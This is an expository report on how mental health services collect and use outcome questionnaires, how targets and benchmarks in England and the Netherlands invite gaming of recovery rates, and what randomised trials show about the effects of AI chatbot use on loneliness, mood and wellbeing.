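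Joint Commission's *Behavioral Health Care and Human Services Accreditation Organization Survey Activity Guide* (2026) describes how inspectors check an organisation's use of progress questionnaires. They follow individual clients' care through the organisation by reading records and interviewing staff, and they may watch a client being given a questionnaire. They also ask clients whether they understand how the questionnaire tracks their progress and whether anyone on the care team has discussed the data with them. This is a much better test than looking for a completed form, though it covers only the clients inspectors select.

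The standard applied to more than 3,000 organisations in 2021, but not to mental health services accredited under the Joint Commission's hospital or ambulatory programmes. It probably has little influence on therapists working alone, who made up 70% of the North Carolina sample.

CARF, another accreditor, requires written procedures that name the tools a programme will use. NCQA, which sets quality measures for US health plans, counts how many patients with depression have a PHQ-9 score in their records, and separately how many respond or recover within four to eight months. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a ten-year payment scheme called ACCESS in July 2026. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it rewards results instead of required activities. *What primary care physicians need to know* (Medical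 Economics, 2026) reports that these results include improvement in depression symptoms.

### Use or only paperwork

In *Joint Commission BHC NACBH Update 2019*, Finken (2019) reports that inspectors found breaches of the new standard at 55% of 1,231 full inspections from June 2018 to May 2019. Of the 723 breaches, 445 were for failing to choose a standardised instrument. Williams gives a rate of 50% for January 2018 to June 2021, which falls to 48% when Finken's twelve months are left out.

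The new rule was stricter, so the jump from 8% doesn't mean that care got worse. But the jump does show that announcing a requirement a year in advance was not enough to make organisations comply. Recent progress is harder to judge because a later Joint Commission article on common problems focuses on inspectors' observations instead of non-compliance rates.

A national service can collect scores at nearly every session if collection is part of its ordinary work, as it is in England. But the trial by Delgadillo and colleagues suggests that therapists there could use the scores better with alerts and training.

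The VA made measurement-based care a national goal, and use was low at the time of the 2017 survey. In *Implementing measurement-based care in virtual mental health services for rural veterans*, a 2026 survey, 40 of 46 therapists reported using measurement-based care, with a median of 82% of their patients. The sample was small and the figures were again self-reported, so they don't show how much practice changed across the VA.

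There is reasonable evidence that mandates can increase the collection of outcome scores, especially with suitable software, but little evidence that they make clinicians use the scores. It also matters what a mandate counts, because a clinic can satisfy NCQA's measure by recording PHQ-9 scores that nobody discusses, but would have more trouble satisfying an inspector who asks the client whether the scores were discussed.

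### What has raised use

In *A National Quality Improvement Collaborative for the clinical use of outcome measurement*, Metz, Veerbeek and colleagues (2017) evaluated a one-year, government-sponsored programme in the Netherlands that tried to help 21 clinical teams change how they worked. Staff attended conferences and training sessions, some with patient representatives. Each team then set its own goals for using scores, tried out changes, checked the results and adjusted its plan, with support from management.

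Fourteen of the teams had a similar comparison team from the same organisation. In six of these pairs, the researchers randomly chose which team would join the programme first. Clinicians rated 22 statements, such as "I use the ROM scores to evaluate the course of treatment", from 1 to 5. In the randomised teams that joined, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.82. The control teams' average at the end was 2.89.

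This is a large difference, but the trial was small and did not measure use directly. Only 19 clinicians in the programme and 15 in the control group answered the final survey. They knew what the programme was meant to achieve, and the score combined how much they used questionnaires with how useful they found them. The researchers analysed clinicians as if they were independent, although colleagues on a team influence each other, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The often-quoted effect sizes of 0.99 for all the teams in the programme and 1.25 for the randomised ones compare those teams' scores before and after the programme, not their scores with the control teams' scores. Software logs showing who opened reports, and notes showing what they did next, would have been more convincing evidence of use.

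*Measurement-Based Care in a Remote Intensive Outpatient Program* shows that a programme can collect questionnaires successfully before its clinicians are persuaded. Clients completed questionnaires for about 80% of sessions in the first four months, but clinicians' attitudes were neutral on average a month after the launch. The programme learned that it needed a simpler schedule, continuing training and regular case discussions.

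### Time, skill and authority to respond

A score changes care only if someone has time to look at it, knows what it means and is allowed to act on it. *Digital mental health treatment implementation playbook* describes pilot projects in US health care organisations, some of which assigned a care manager or behavioural health specialist to collect or review patients' answers, while others had no formal process for monitoring progress. An AI assistant could read every score, so it would have less trouble finding time than understanding the scores or being allowed to act on them.

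Training can help clinicians develop the skills to use measurement. In North Carolina, trained clinicians were 13 percentage points more likely to use questionnaires at least occasionally than otherwise similar clinicians without training, though clinicians already interested in measurement may have been more likely to seek training. Therapists need to learn how to read a graph, and they also need some idea of what to try when a client isn't improving.

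How much a therapist can change a client's treatment depends on the organisation. A therapist may see that weekly sessions aren't working but have no power to offer two a week, change the medication or move the client to another service. The fixed timetables of the Dutch programmes for personality disorders may have limited therapists in the same way.

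## What happens when scores decide payment and ranking

US accreditors check whether clinics use questionnaires. England and the Netherlands judged services by the scores themselves, through national targets, published comparisons and plans to pay for results. This gives managers a strong reason to take outcomes seriously, but also a reason to raise the scores in whatever way is easiest.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery* (Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow, 2023) repeats two anecdotes from English hospitals. In one, staff under pressure to shorten the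 time patients spent on trolleys took the wheels off the trolleys and counted them as beds. In the other, hospitals kept patients waiting outside in ambulances to meet a four-hour limit in emergency departments.

### Five ways to raise a recovery rate

A therapy service can raise its recovery rate without helping more people to recover. It can:

- admit patients who are likely to meet the criterion and send the others elsewhere
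- choose a good week for the last questionnaire
- coach patients on their answers, or ask them to answer again
- discharge patients as soon as their scores fall below the cut-off
- leave people who drop out early out of the calculation.

Only coaching requires false answers. Early discharge works because scores vary by chance. Suppose a patient has improved from a PHQ-9 score of 17 to a true level of 11, just inside the clinical range, and her anxiety score is already low. If the typical measurement error is 2.3 points, as in the earlier worked example, she has about a 26% chance of scoring 9 or less at any one session. If the errors are independent and the therapist discharges her the first time she scores that low, she has a 70% chance of being counted as recovered within four sessions, although her depression hasn't changed in that time.

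A therapist might also discharge her then for good reasons, since she has improved and other people are waiting. The records would look the same either way, so this kind of gaming is hard to detect.

### England's targets and payment scheme

England's public talking-therapy service, NHS Talking Therapies, was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) from its start in 2008 until 2023. Because it collects scores at every session, it usually has a recent score even for someone who stops coming without warning. Services send their data to a national body every month, and anyone can look up the results for a local area.

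For years the government's target was for 50% of eligible patients to recover. The national rate stayed just below this until January 2017, when it reached 50.1% (NHS Digital, 2017). The current targets are 50% for reliable recovery and 68% for reliable improvement. In March 2026, 57,590 people finished a course of treatment, and NHS England excluded 2,448 who had started below the clinical cut-offs. Of the remaining 55,142 patients, 26,713 (48.4%) recovered reliably. About 860 more reliable recoveries nationwide would have met the 50% target, so small changes in how services select or discharge patients could decide whether they meet it.

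Officials also designed a way to pay for results. *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, Monitor and NHS England's guide for 2015/16, describes a system that combines a basic price for each patient with a payment that depends on ten measures. In the suggested version, clinical outcomes have half the weight. The rest is split among patient satisfaction, daily functioning, employment, choice of therapy and five measures of access, such as how many older people the service treats.

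The clinical payment is zero unless the patient improves reliably. A patient who also recovers earns the service the full amount. For one who improves reliably without recovering, the service gets a share:

share of payment = (first score − last score) ÷ (first score − cut-off)

A fall from 22 to 14 on the PHQ-9 earns 67% (8 ÷ 12). Falls from 16 to 11 and from 11 to 6 earn nothing, because each is one point short of reliable change.

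In the guide's example, treating a patient costs £750 and the service achieves 50% of the possible outcome score. The full price is set at £1,500 so that the service covers its costs at its present performance, and each extra percentage point is worth £15 per patient. The guide advises making no more than half of the contract depend on performance at first, but suggests that the share could rise to as much as 100% over about five years.

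Wheeler and colleagues describe outcome-based payment as mandatory from April 2018, but replies to freedom-of-information requests show that some areas never used it. NHS Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire ICB's *NHS Talking Therapies* (2025) says that the policy became optional after discussions in 2017 revealed problems with the quality and completeness of the national data, and that the Bristol area did not adopt it. NHS Greater Manchester's *NHS Talking Therapies service providers within a Clinical Commissioning Group region* (2025) says that local health bodies there adopted a version of the ten measures for reporting only. England therefore provides better evidence about the effects of targets and publicity than about those of payment.

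### How the definition of success favours some patients

Wheeler and colleagues examined which patients a service would want to treat if it cared only about its success rate. They used the records of 7,064 patients with first and last scores at a single IAPT service between 2009 and 2012, and applied different definitions of success to the same scores. The definitions included the programme's own recovery criterion and reliable change on both the PHQ-9 (6 points) and the GAD-7 (5 points). For each definition, they analysed only patients whose starting scores made success possible.

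| Depression at the start (PHQ-9) | Recovered | Reliably improved on both scales |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (5–9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10–14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15–19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20–27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |

Patients with severe depression were the least likely to recover but about twice as likely as those with mild depression to improve reliably. Much of this follows from how the two outcomes are calculated. Someone who starts at 11 on the PHQ-9 needs to lose only 2 points to get below the cut-off, while someone who starts at 24 needs to lose 15. Reliable improvement is hardest for people who start with few points to lose.

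Suppose a service treats 100 patients with moderate depression and 100 with severe depression, with the success rates shown in the table. If it replaces 50 of the severe patients with moderate ones, its recovery rate rises from 36% to 42% with no change in treatment. Its rate of reliable improvement falls from 37.5% to 36%.

The study shows that services have an incentive to select patients, but not that they do so, and its data predate outcome-based payment. Wheeler and colleagues point out that a service can drift towards easier patients without anyone planning it if it keeps adjusting its referrals and treatment lengths to improve its results. They don't claim that one criterion is right. Favouring severe patients may be sensible because they have the most to gain, but the programme was designed for people with at least moderate problems, not especially for the most severe cases.

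The payment guide proposed higher basic prices for patients with more complex needs, so that services would not "cherry pick" easy cases. This should help, but the service's own staff assess each patient's needs and could exaggerate their complexity.

### People who leave after one session

The most public argument about the programme's figures is about people who never finish treatment. A patient counts as finishing a course after attending at least two sessions, and the recovery rate covers only those patients. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports that in 2021/22 services received 1.81 million referrals, 1.24 million people entered treatment and 688,000 finished a course. The recovery rate was 50.2%, just above the target.

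If nobody who left after one session recovered, about 28% of everyone who entered treatment would have recovered. The figure is approximate, because the people who enter treatment in a given year are not exactly the same as those who finish in it, and it is a lower bound, because some who leave early have got what they needed or get better on their own. Scott (2024), in *'Thanks, but no thanks'*, notes that there are no published data on people who attended only one session, so nobody can say how far above 28% the true rate is.

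The size of the group also depends on who counts as a patient. *Understanding differences in mental health service use by men* reports that 978,477 people attended an assessment nationally in 2017–18. About 40% left after that one appointment and 53% completed a course of treatment, while services classed only 3% as unsuitable. Clark, Canvin and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)*, report that 81% of people "believed suitable for treatment" have at least two sessions. This higher figure covers only people whom the services themselves judged suitable.

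The NHS says that most people who don't complete treatment have more serious mental health problems, and that clearer information about what the service treats should reduce unsuitable referrals. This may be a fair explanation, but it also implies that leaving out people who drop out makes the recovery rate look better. In Wheeler's data, 15% of patients who attended less than a quarter of their sessions recovered, compared with 57.5% of those who attended more than three-quarters.

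Another target may have made the problem worse. Since 2015, services have had to start treating 75% of patients within six weeks, but the target covers only the first appointment. In 2021/22, 91% of patients started on time. The average wait was 21 days for the first appointment and then another 50 days for the second. An analysis by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, found that 42% of people who started treatment had only one session. Experts and doctors told the magazine that services may rush the first appointment because of the target and have no similar incentive to provide the second promptly. That is plausible, but a shortage of therapists could also explain the long second wait. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with waits before 2015.

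### The case for the programme's data

The programme's best defence is that it has scores for almost everyone who finishes a course of treatment. Clark and colleagues report first and last scores for 98% of these patients, compared with 38% in a survey of services before the programme began. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* adds that the earlier services probably overestimated their success, since people with missing scores tend to have worse outcomes.

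If a service has scores for 38% of its patients and half of those patients recover, its true recovery rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. With scores for 98%, the range is 49% to 51%, so a manager can't improve the reported results much by omitting the forms of patients who did badly.

Clark and colleagues also found little evidence that services got good results by selecting patients. Areas that gave a course of treatment to a larger share of the people entering treatment had higher rates of reliable improvement in both years studied, and patients' average severity at the start varied little between areas. If selection were the main reason for good results, the most selective services should have had the best results. But the analysis used averages for about 210 areas, so it can't rule out selection in particular services. Clark also advises NHS England on the programme, so he isn't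 independent of it.

Complete data don't protect against every kind of gaming. Collecting a score at every session prevents services from hiding patients who stop coming, but it also gives therapists a score to consult when deciding whether to end treatment. *Psychological therapies for depression and cardiovascular risk* notes that clinicians base the decision to end a course partly on whether the patient has met the criteria for improvement. Complete data collection also doesn't correct answers that someone has changed.

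### Allegations of manipulated data

Elizabeth Cotton of Cardiff Metropolitan University surveyed 650 IAPT workers in 2019. The British Sociological Association (2021) reports that 41% of them said they had been asked to manipulate data. Some said managers had encouraged them to coach patients on questionnaires about the service, or to repeat the questionnaires until the answers were positive. One worker reported being told that staff could fill in clients' forms for them to improve the results.

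Another worker described being told not to upload questionnaires that showed a specific anxiety disorder, so that the patient would count as recovered. This would work because recovery requires scores below the cut-off for both depression and anxiety, and a general anxiety scale can miss a problem that a specialised one detects. The worker said people often came back within weeks of discharge.

These are serious and specific allegations, but the 41% can't be applied to the whole workforce. The association's account doesn't explain how Cotton recruited the respondents. She had publicised an earlier survey in *Deprofessionalised, downgraded and demoralised* (2016), an article arguing that mental healthcare was going backwards. Recruiting this way would tend to attract workers with complaints. Cotton also writes in The Conversation's *Mental health services in England are being uberised* that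 41% "claimed to have been asked", which doesn't show how many complied or how many scores changed.

Claire Murdoch, then the NHS's national mental health director, replied that patients give their views on the service outside treatment sessions, without the therapist present. She also advised therapists with concerns to report them to their professional body (Dalton, 2021, *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims*). Her reply addresses the claim about coaching on satisfaction questionnaires, but not the claims that staff filled in forms for patients or withheld symptom scores.

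Counsellors also describe pressure in *Slaves to the machine*, published by BACP, a British professional body for counsellors. Some admit trying to get around the requirements for recording outcomes. Their accounts are evidence that they avoided the system, but not that they inflated its results.

An audit could do more to settle the matter by comparing patients' original answers with the scores in the national dataset. Analysts could also check whether unusually many patients end treatment with a PHQ-9 score of exactly 9 rather than 10, although legitimate discharge decisions could produce the same pattern. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, investigated the integrity of the programme's data. In *Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT)*, Scott (2018) regretted that the office had chosen not to publish the results.

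The NHS recognises the risk. Its Talking Therapies manual tells services that changes should serve effective treatment and "not just aim to improve performance on national standards" (quoted in *Adherence to NHS Talking Therapies*, Parylo, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The manual also gives examples of practices that improve the figures without benefiting patients.

### The Dutch national benchmark

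The Netherlands tried to use outcome scores to compare providers across the country. A 2006 law made health insurers compete for customers and providers compete for contracts with insurers. Insurers were supposed to buy care based on price and quality, so they needed a measure of quality. A foundation called Stichting Benchmark GGZ (SBG) collected ROM data for this purpose, and nationwide measurement began in 2010.

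De Beurs, Warmerdam and Twisk (2019), in *Bias through selective inclusion and attrition*, describe the system and defend its usefulness. Providers sent their patients' scores to SBG every month. SBG converted scores from different questionnaires to a common scale with a standard deviation of 10 before treatment, then calculated the average improvement of each provider's patients after treatment or after a year of it. Providers had five years to reach a 50% response rate, meaning first and last scores for half their treatments. By 2016 the national rate was 47%, but some providers had only 20% and others more than 90%.

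With so many missing scores, a provider could look good because the missing scores belonged to patients who did badly. De Beurs and colleagues tested this with data from 113,707 treatments at 135 providers. To correct for missing first scores, they gave more weight to patients who resembled those without one. They estimated missing final scores from the patient's starting severity, functioning and other characteristics, and from the provider's results. They then compared each provider's corrected average with its original one.

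The correction changed the average by at least half a point for 29 providers (21%). Sixteen of these had looked better than they should have, and 13 worse. The largest change was about 1.5 points. Since the providers' averages ranged from −0.6 to 15.3, errors of this size would hardly affect the top or bottom of a ranking but could easily reorder the middle. Among providers with a response rate of at least 50%, only four were off by half a point or more. De Beurs and colleagues therefore consider 50% sufficient, although fewer than half of the providers reached it.

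This is good evidence that missing data did limited damage under the conditions of the time. Insurers were rewarding providers for high response rates, and nobody was yet paying for good outcomes, so providers had little reason to hide their failures. De Beurs and colleagues acknowledge that payment by results could change this, but they are too confident that their method would reveal hidden failures. Suppose a provider has 100 similar patients, and 50 improve by 14 points while 50 don't improve, so the true average improvement is 7 points. If the provider collects final scores only from the 50 who improved, its average is 14, and a method that estimates missing scores from similar patients at the same provider will estimate that the other 50 also improved by about 14 points.

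The psychiatrist Jim van Os and colleagues raised a more basic objection, questioning whether ROM scores could measure the quality of care at all. Providers treat different people, and average improvement doesn't show how much of the change the treatment caused. In 2017, the Netherlands Court of Audit also concluded that the data were unsuitable for comparing providers. De Beurs and colleagues cite further warnings that providers would select the most treatable patients and that benchmarking would damage the clinical use of ROM.

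Documented evidence supports the last of these warnings. Some providers measured patients only at the start and end of treatment, which was enough for SBG but useless for noticing that a patient was getting worse during treatment. These providers did the part of ROM that others checked and left out the part that helps patients, though they didn't falsify anything.

The system failed over privacy as well as validity. Patients had filled in the questionnaires for their treatment, and many had not explicitly agreed to have their answers used to compare providers. A new foundation, Akwa GGZ, replaced SBG and eventually destroyed the database it had inherited. De Beurs and colleagues describe its plans to ask patients for explicit consent, make publication of results voluntary, and give more attention to ROM's use in treatment. These changes are reasonable, but the first two make comparisons harder,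 because patients who consent may differ from those who refuse, and providers with poor results can choose not to publish them.

### Which safeguards have evidence

Rules on completeness have the strongest support. England's session-by-session rule leaves few scores missing, and the Dutch analysis shows that errors grow as more go missing. England also counts missing scores as failures, so services gain nothing by losing them. But the rule doesn't protect patients who are left out of the published rates. Parylo and colleagues found that England has no consistent national indicator of whether patients stay in treatment, and they recommend introducing one. Publishing results for everyone who enters treatment, alongside the present rates, would make it harder for a service to look good while losing half of its patients.

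Adjusting for case mix (the kinds of patients a provider treats) is also well founded. In the Dutch data, a patient's starting score was by far the best predictor of the final score, followed by a clinician's rating of functioning. Age and social status added very little. Comparing patients who started at a similar level therefore removes much of the advantage of treating easier cases. It can't remove differences that nobody recorded. For example, de Beurs and colleagues had no data on employment, which predicted success in Wheeler's study.

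Using two criteria that favour different patients should also discourage services from selecting patients. In the example based on Wheeler's figures, replacing severe patients with moderate ones raised the recovery rate but lowered the reliable improvement rate. England now has targets for both reliable improvement and reliable recovery. This is better than the old recovery target alone, but nobody has tested whether it changes which patients services admit.

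Independent collection makes sense because it stops people from administering the questionnaire that measures their own performance. In trials of feedback, effects were larger on the questionnaire that clients discussed with their therapist than on other questionnaires, which is some indirect evidence for independent collection. But it can reduce the number of answers. In England's payment pilot, the response rate for satisfaction questionnaires peaked at 16%, and almost all the answers were positive.

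Existing public records avoid both problems, because therapists can't coach patients on them and patients don't have to fill them in. *The effect of adult psychological therapies on employment and earnings* (2026) links the programme's patients to official records of their work and pay. Such records are suited to occasional checks on whether good scores go with better lives, but they can't replace questionnaires, because a person can earn more and still be depressed.

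## What psychological scales have shown about people who use AI assistants

Since 2025, researchers have given thousands of AI users the kinds of questionnaires that clinics use. Most of their trials compare group averages over a few weeks, and most find little or no effect on general wellbeing. Results on loneliness are mixed. In one trial, regular ChatGPT users felt slightly less lonely after two weeks without AI. Two studies of chatbots used for mental health report less depression, but one had no control group and the other lost more than a third of its participants.

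### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published one of the first large trials, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by typing or by speaking to a neutral or more engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

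The original version of the paper reported some differences between these conditions, but the revised version found that none had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, because people may turn to a chatbot more often when they are lonely. The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed its users on average, because no group went without it.

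*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined the same trial with a survey of more than 4,000 users and an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. An average over all users could easily hide an effect limited to that group.

### Warm and cold versions of one assistant

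*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed trial, which varied the assistant's personality. The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by altering its internal activity. The warmest versions were "relationship-seeking", meaning they joked, expressed emotions, talked about themselves and showed a friendly interest in the user. The coldest were formal and avoided all this. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version, to either emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

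Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation, and their attachment to the AI every week. At the start and end of the month, they filled in four established scales: a four-question measure of depression and anxiety, an eight-question loneliness scale, a six-question scale of social ties, and the WHO-5 wellbeing index. The researchers combined the four scales into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

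Relationship-seeking versions of the AI left people in a better mood than relationship-avoiding ones, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this difference shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and their social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects of the AI's warmth.

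To compare using an AI every day with hardly using one, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people who had a single conversation and answered the scales again a month later. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who discussed politics did slightly better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. They didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, so this comparison is weaker than the randomised one between topics, in which emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations.

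The weekly ratings are more worrying than the wellbeing scores. People who used relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month even as they found the AI less engaging. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency because their ratings of wanting the AI rose while their ratings of liking it fell. Some people would have shown this pattern by chance, since everyone had to fall into one of four patterns of rising or falling ratings, so the 23% isn't a rate of addiction. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern.

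### Following an AI's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested the effect of a single 20-minute chat with GPT-4o on a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with the model's instructions varying between groups, and a ninth discussed hobbies. All participants filled in questionnaires before the chat, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. The questionnaires included short depression and anxiety scales and the WHO-5, and the researchers merged the answers into one wellbeing score. About 95% of participants returned for the last survey.

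Three-quarters of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of those who had discussed hobbies. But straight after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on wellbeing than the hobby group. At follow-up the gap was 0.02 and no longer distinguishable from zero.

Within the advice groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at follow-up. The same difference was 0.17 among people who had only talked about hobbies, so the 0.11 doesn't prove that the advice worked, though a developer could easily present it that way. People who follow advice of any kind may be more motivated or optimistic, and some people may have reported both following the advice and improving because they thought the researchers expected it.

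Ratings of the original problem, like those on PSYCHLOPS, might still have picked up a benefit that the general wellbeing score missed.

### Why a better mood may not last

In both of these trials, how people felt straight after a conversation poorly predicted how they felt weeks later. One reason is that a brief lift in mood has little effect on the average. If a conversation raises someone's mood by 2.5 points for an hour, their average over 16 waking hours rises by about 0.16 points, which is unlikely to change how they answer a question about the past two weeks.

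People also get used to a pleasant conversation. In the first session, Kirk's participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and those of the cold ones had risen. Participants rated the two about equally helpful throughout. A developer who asked users to rate one conversation would therefore have overestimated how much they would like the warm version a month later.

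Talking about a problem can be unpleasant and still worthwhile, as it was for Samira when she began discussing the attack in therapy. In Luettgau's trial, talking about problems was unpleasant but had no lasting effect. A low mood rating after a conversation is therefore not good evidence that the conversation did harm.

A conversation can improve someone's mood and still replace something that would have done them more good. An evening with a friendly chatbot may be better than an evening alone but worse than one with a friend. Mood ratings before and after the chat can't reveal this, because they don't show what the person would otherwise have done.

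### Loneliness with and without AI

Researchers can study what AI use replaces by having people stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block the main services. Participants completed a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which asks how often people feel alone or cut off from others, five times by the end of the 14 days and once more two weeks later. They also answered questions about mood, general wellbeing and social life.

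Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than one day without it (β, p = 0.03), which would be one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference was 0.16. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect grew, but it doesn't seem to have vanished. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

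This trial is the best evidence so far that everyday use of an assistant can make people slightly lonelier, but it has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed the purpose. The final survey reached 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the one-day group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found. Everyone had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who rely on it most.

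Trials that assign people to use a chatbot have had different results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Participants completed the 20-item UCLA scale and an 18-item scale of social health on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Replika had no significant overall effect on either.

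In a two-week trial, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). In a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, chatting with an AI may have left participants lonelier even if they felt better about the conversation (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026).

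These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Ten minutes a day with a new chatbot takes little time away from other people, whereas someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking colleagues for help. In Zhao's trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, though how many minutes a day they used it made no difference.

Surveys that follow people for longer also link chatbot use with loneliness or lower wellbeing, but they can't establish the cause. 404 Media describes a study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured wellbeing with the Comprehensive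 Inventory of Thriving, which covers several aspects of psychological and social life.

How heavily people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. There was a small indirect link, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, because heavy users tended to remain so, and heavy users at follow-up had lower wellbeing. This group also spent less time with other people. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have been seeing less of others and using the chatbots more.

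### Chatbots used for mental health

The study that most resembles routine outcome monitoring concerns Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 US adults who initially scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. Participants answered both scales at the start, every two weeks until week 6, and at week 10. They also rated their loneliness, social support and progress towards up to three goals of their own.

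| | Start | Week 6 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 305 | 218 | 160 |
| Average PHQ-9 score | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Average GAD-7 score | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| Average loneliness (4 questions) | 12.0 | 10.8 | 10.7 |

The fall in PHQ-9 scores by week 10 corresponds to an effect size of 0.93. This isn't comparable to the 0.15 for feedback in psychotherapy, because it is a change within one group, while 0.15 is a difference between groups. The study had no control group, so the 0.93 includes regression to the mean, which is likely to be large because only people with high scores could join. It also includes the effects of other treatment, since 24% of participants were in psychotherapy and 36% were taking psychiatric medication.

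Not everyone followed the average, and a statistical model that grouped people by how they changed over time classed 48% as "non-responders". People who used Ash more tended to improve more, but feeling better may also have given them more energy to use it. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash and a third holds shares in it, so a controlled trial by another group would be valuable.

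In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), Kuta, Novak and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to an app offering structured AI therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to a control group with no intervention. The two chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks. Everyone filled in four scales before and after. The table shows how much more each chatbot group changed than the control group, in standard deviations.

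| Scale | Structured AI therapy | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 (depression) | −0.47 | −0.44 |
| ODSIS (severity of depression and its effect on daily life) | −0.25 | −0.12 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| WHO-5 (wellbeing; higher is better) | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Only the PHQ-9 results were statistically significant, and the structured app did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. The app's advantage over the control group was 2.7 points and ChatGPT's was 2.5, both less than the 3.3 that Kuta and colleagues take as the minimal important difference. About a quarter of each advantage arose because the control group got slightly worse. People in that group had signed up for a therapy chatbot and had to wait three weeks for it, so disappointment may have affected their answers.

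Only 92 of the 147 participants answered the final survey, and 39% of the app group completed all nine sessions. The trial makes it plausible that regular conversations with a general assistant can relieve mild depression for a few weeks. But the effect was much smaller when the same people's depression was measured on a second scale, and a positive result on only one of four scales is weak support for recommending either chatbot.

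### What the scales have in common and what they miss

Researchers have mostly reused scales that existed before chatbots:

| Scale | What it measures | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, in several lengths | Feeling alone or cut off from others | Kirk, Zhao, Hull, Guingrich and Graziano |
| Lubben Social Network Scale | Family and friends a person sees or can rely on | Kirk, Zhao |
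| PHQ and GAD scales, in several lengths | Symptoms of depression and anxiety | Luettgau, Kirk, Hull, Kuta |
| WHO-5 | Positive feelings over the past two weeks | Luettgau, Kirk, Kuta |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, adapted | Difficulty controlling AI use, and its consequences | Suh |

A study's result can depend on which scale it uses. Zhao's trial found an effect on loneliness but none on general wellbeing, so researchers using only the WHO-5 might have concluded that giving up AI makes no difference. Depression scales suit Hull's participants, who all had marked symptoms, better than a general sample, in which many people already score too low to show much improvement.

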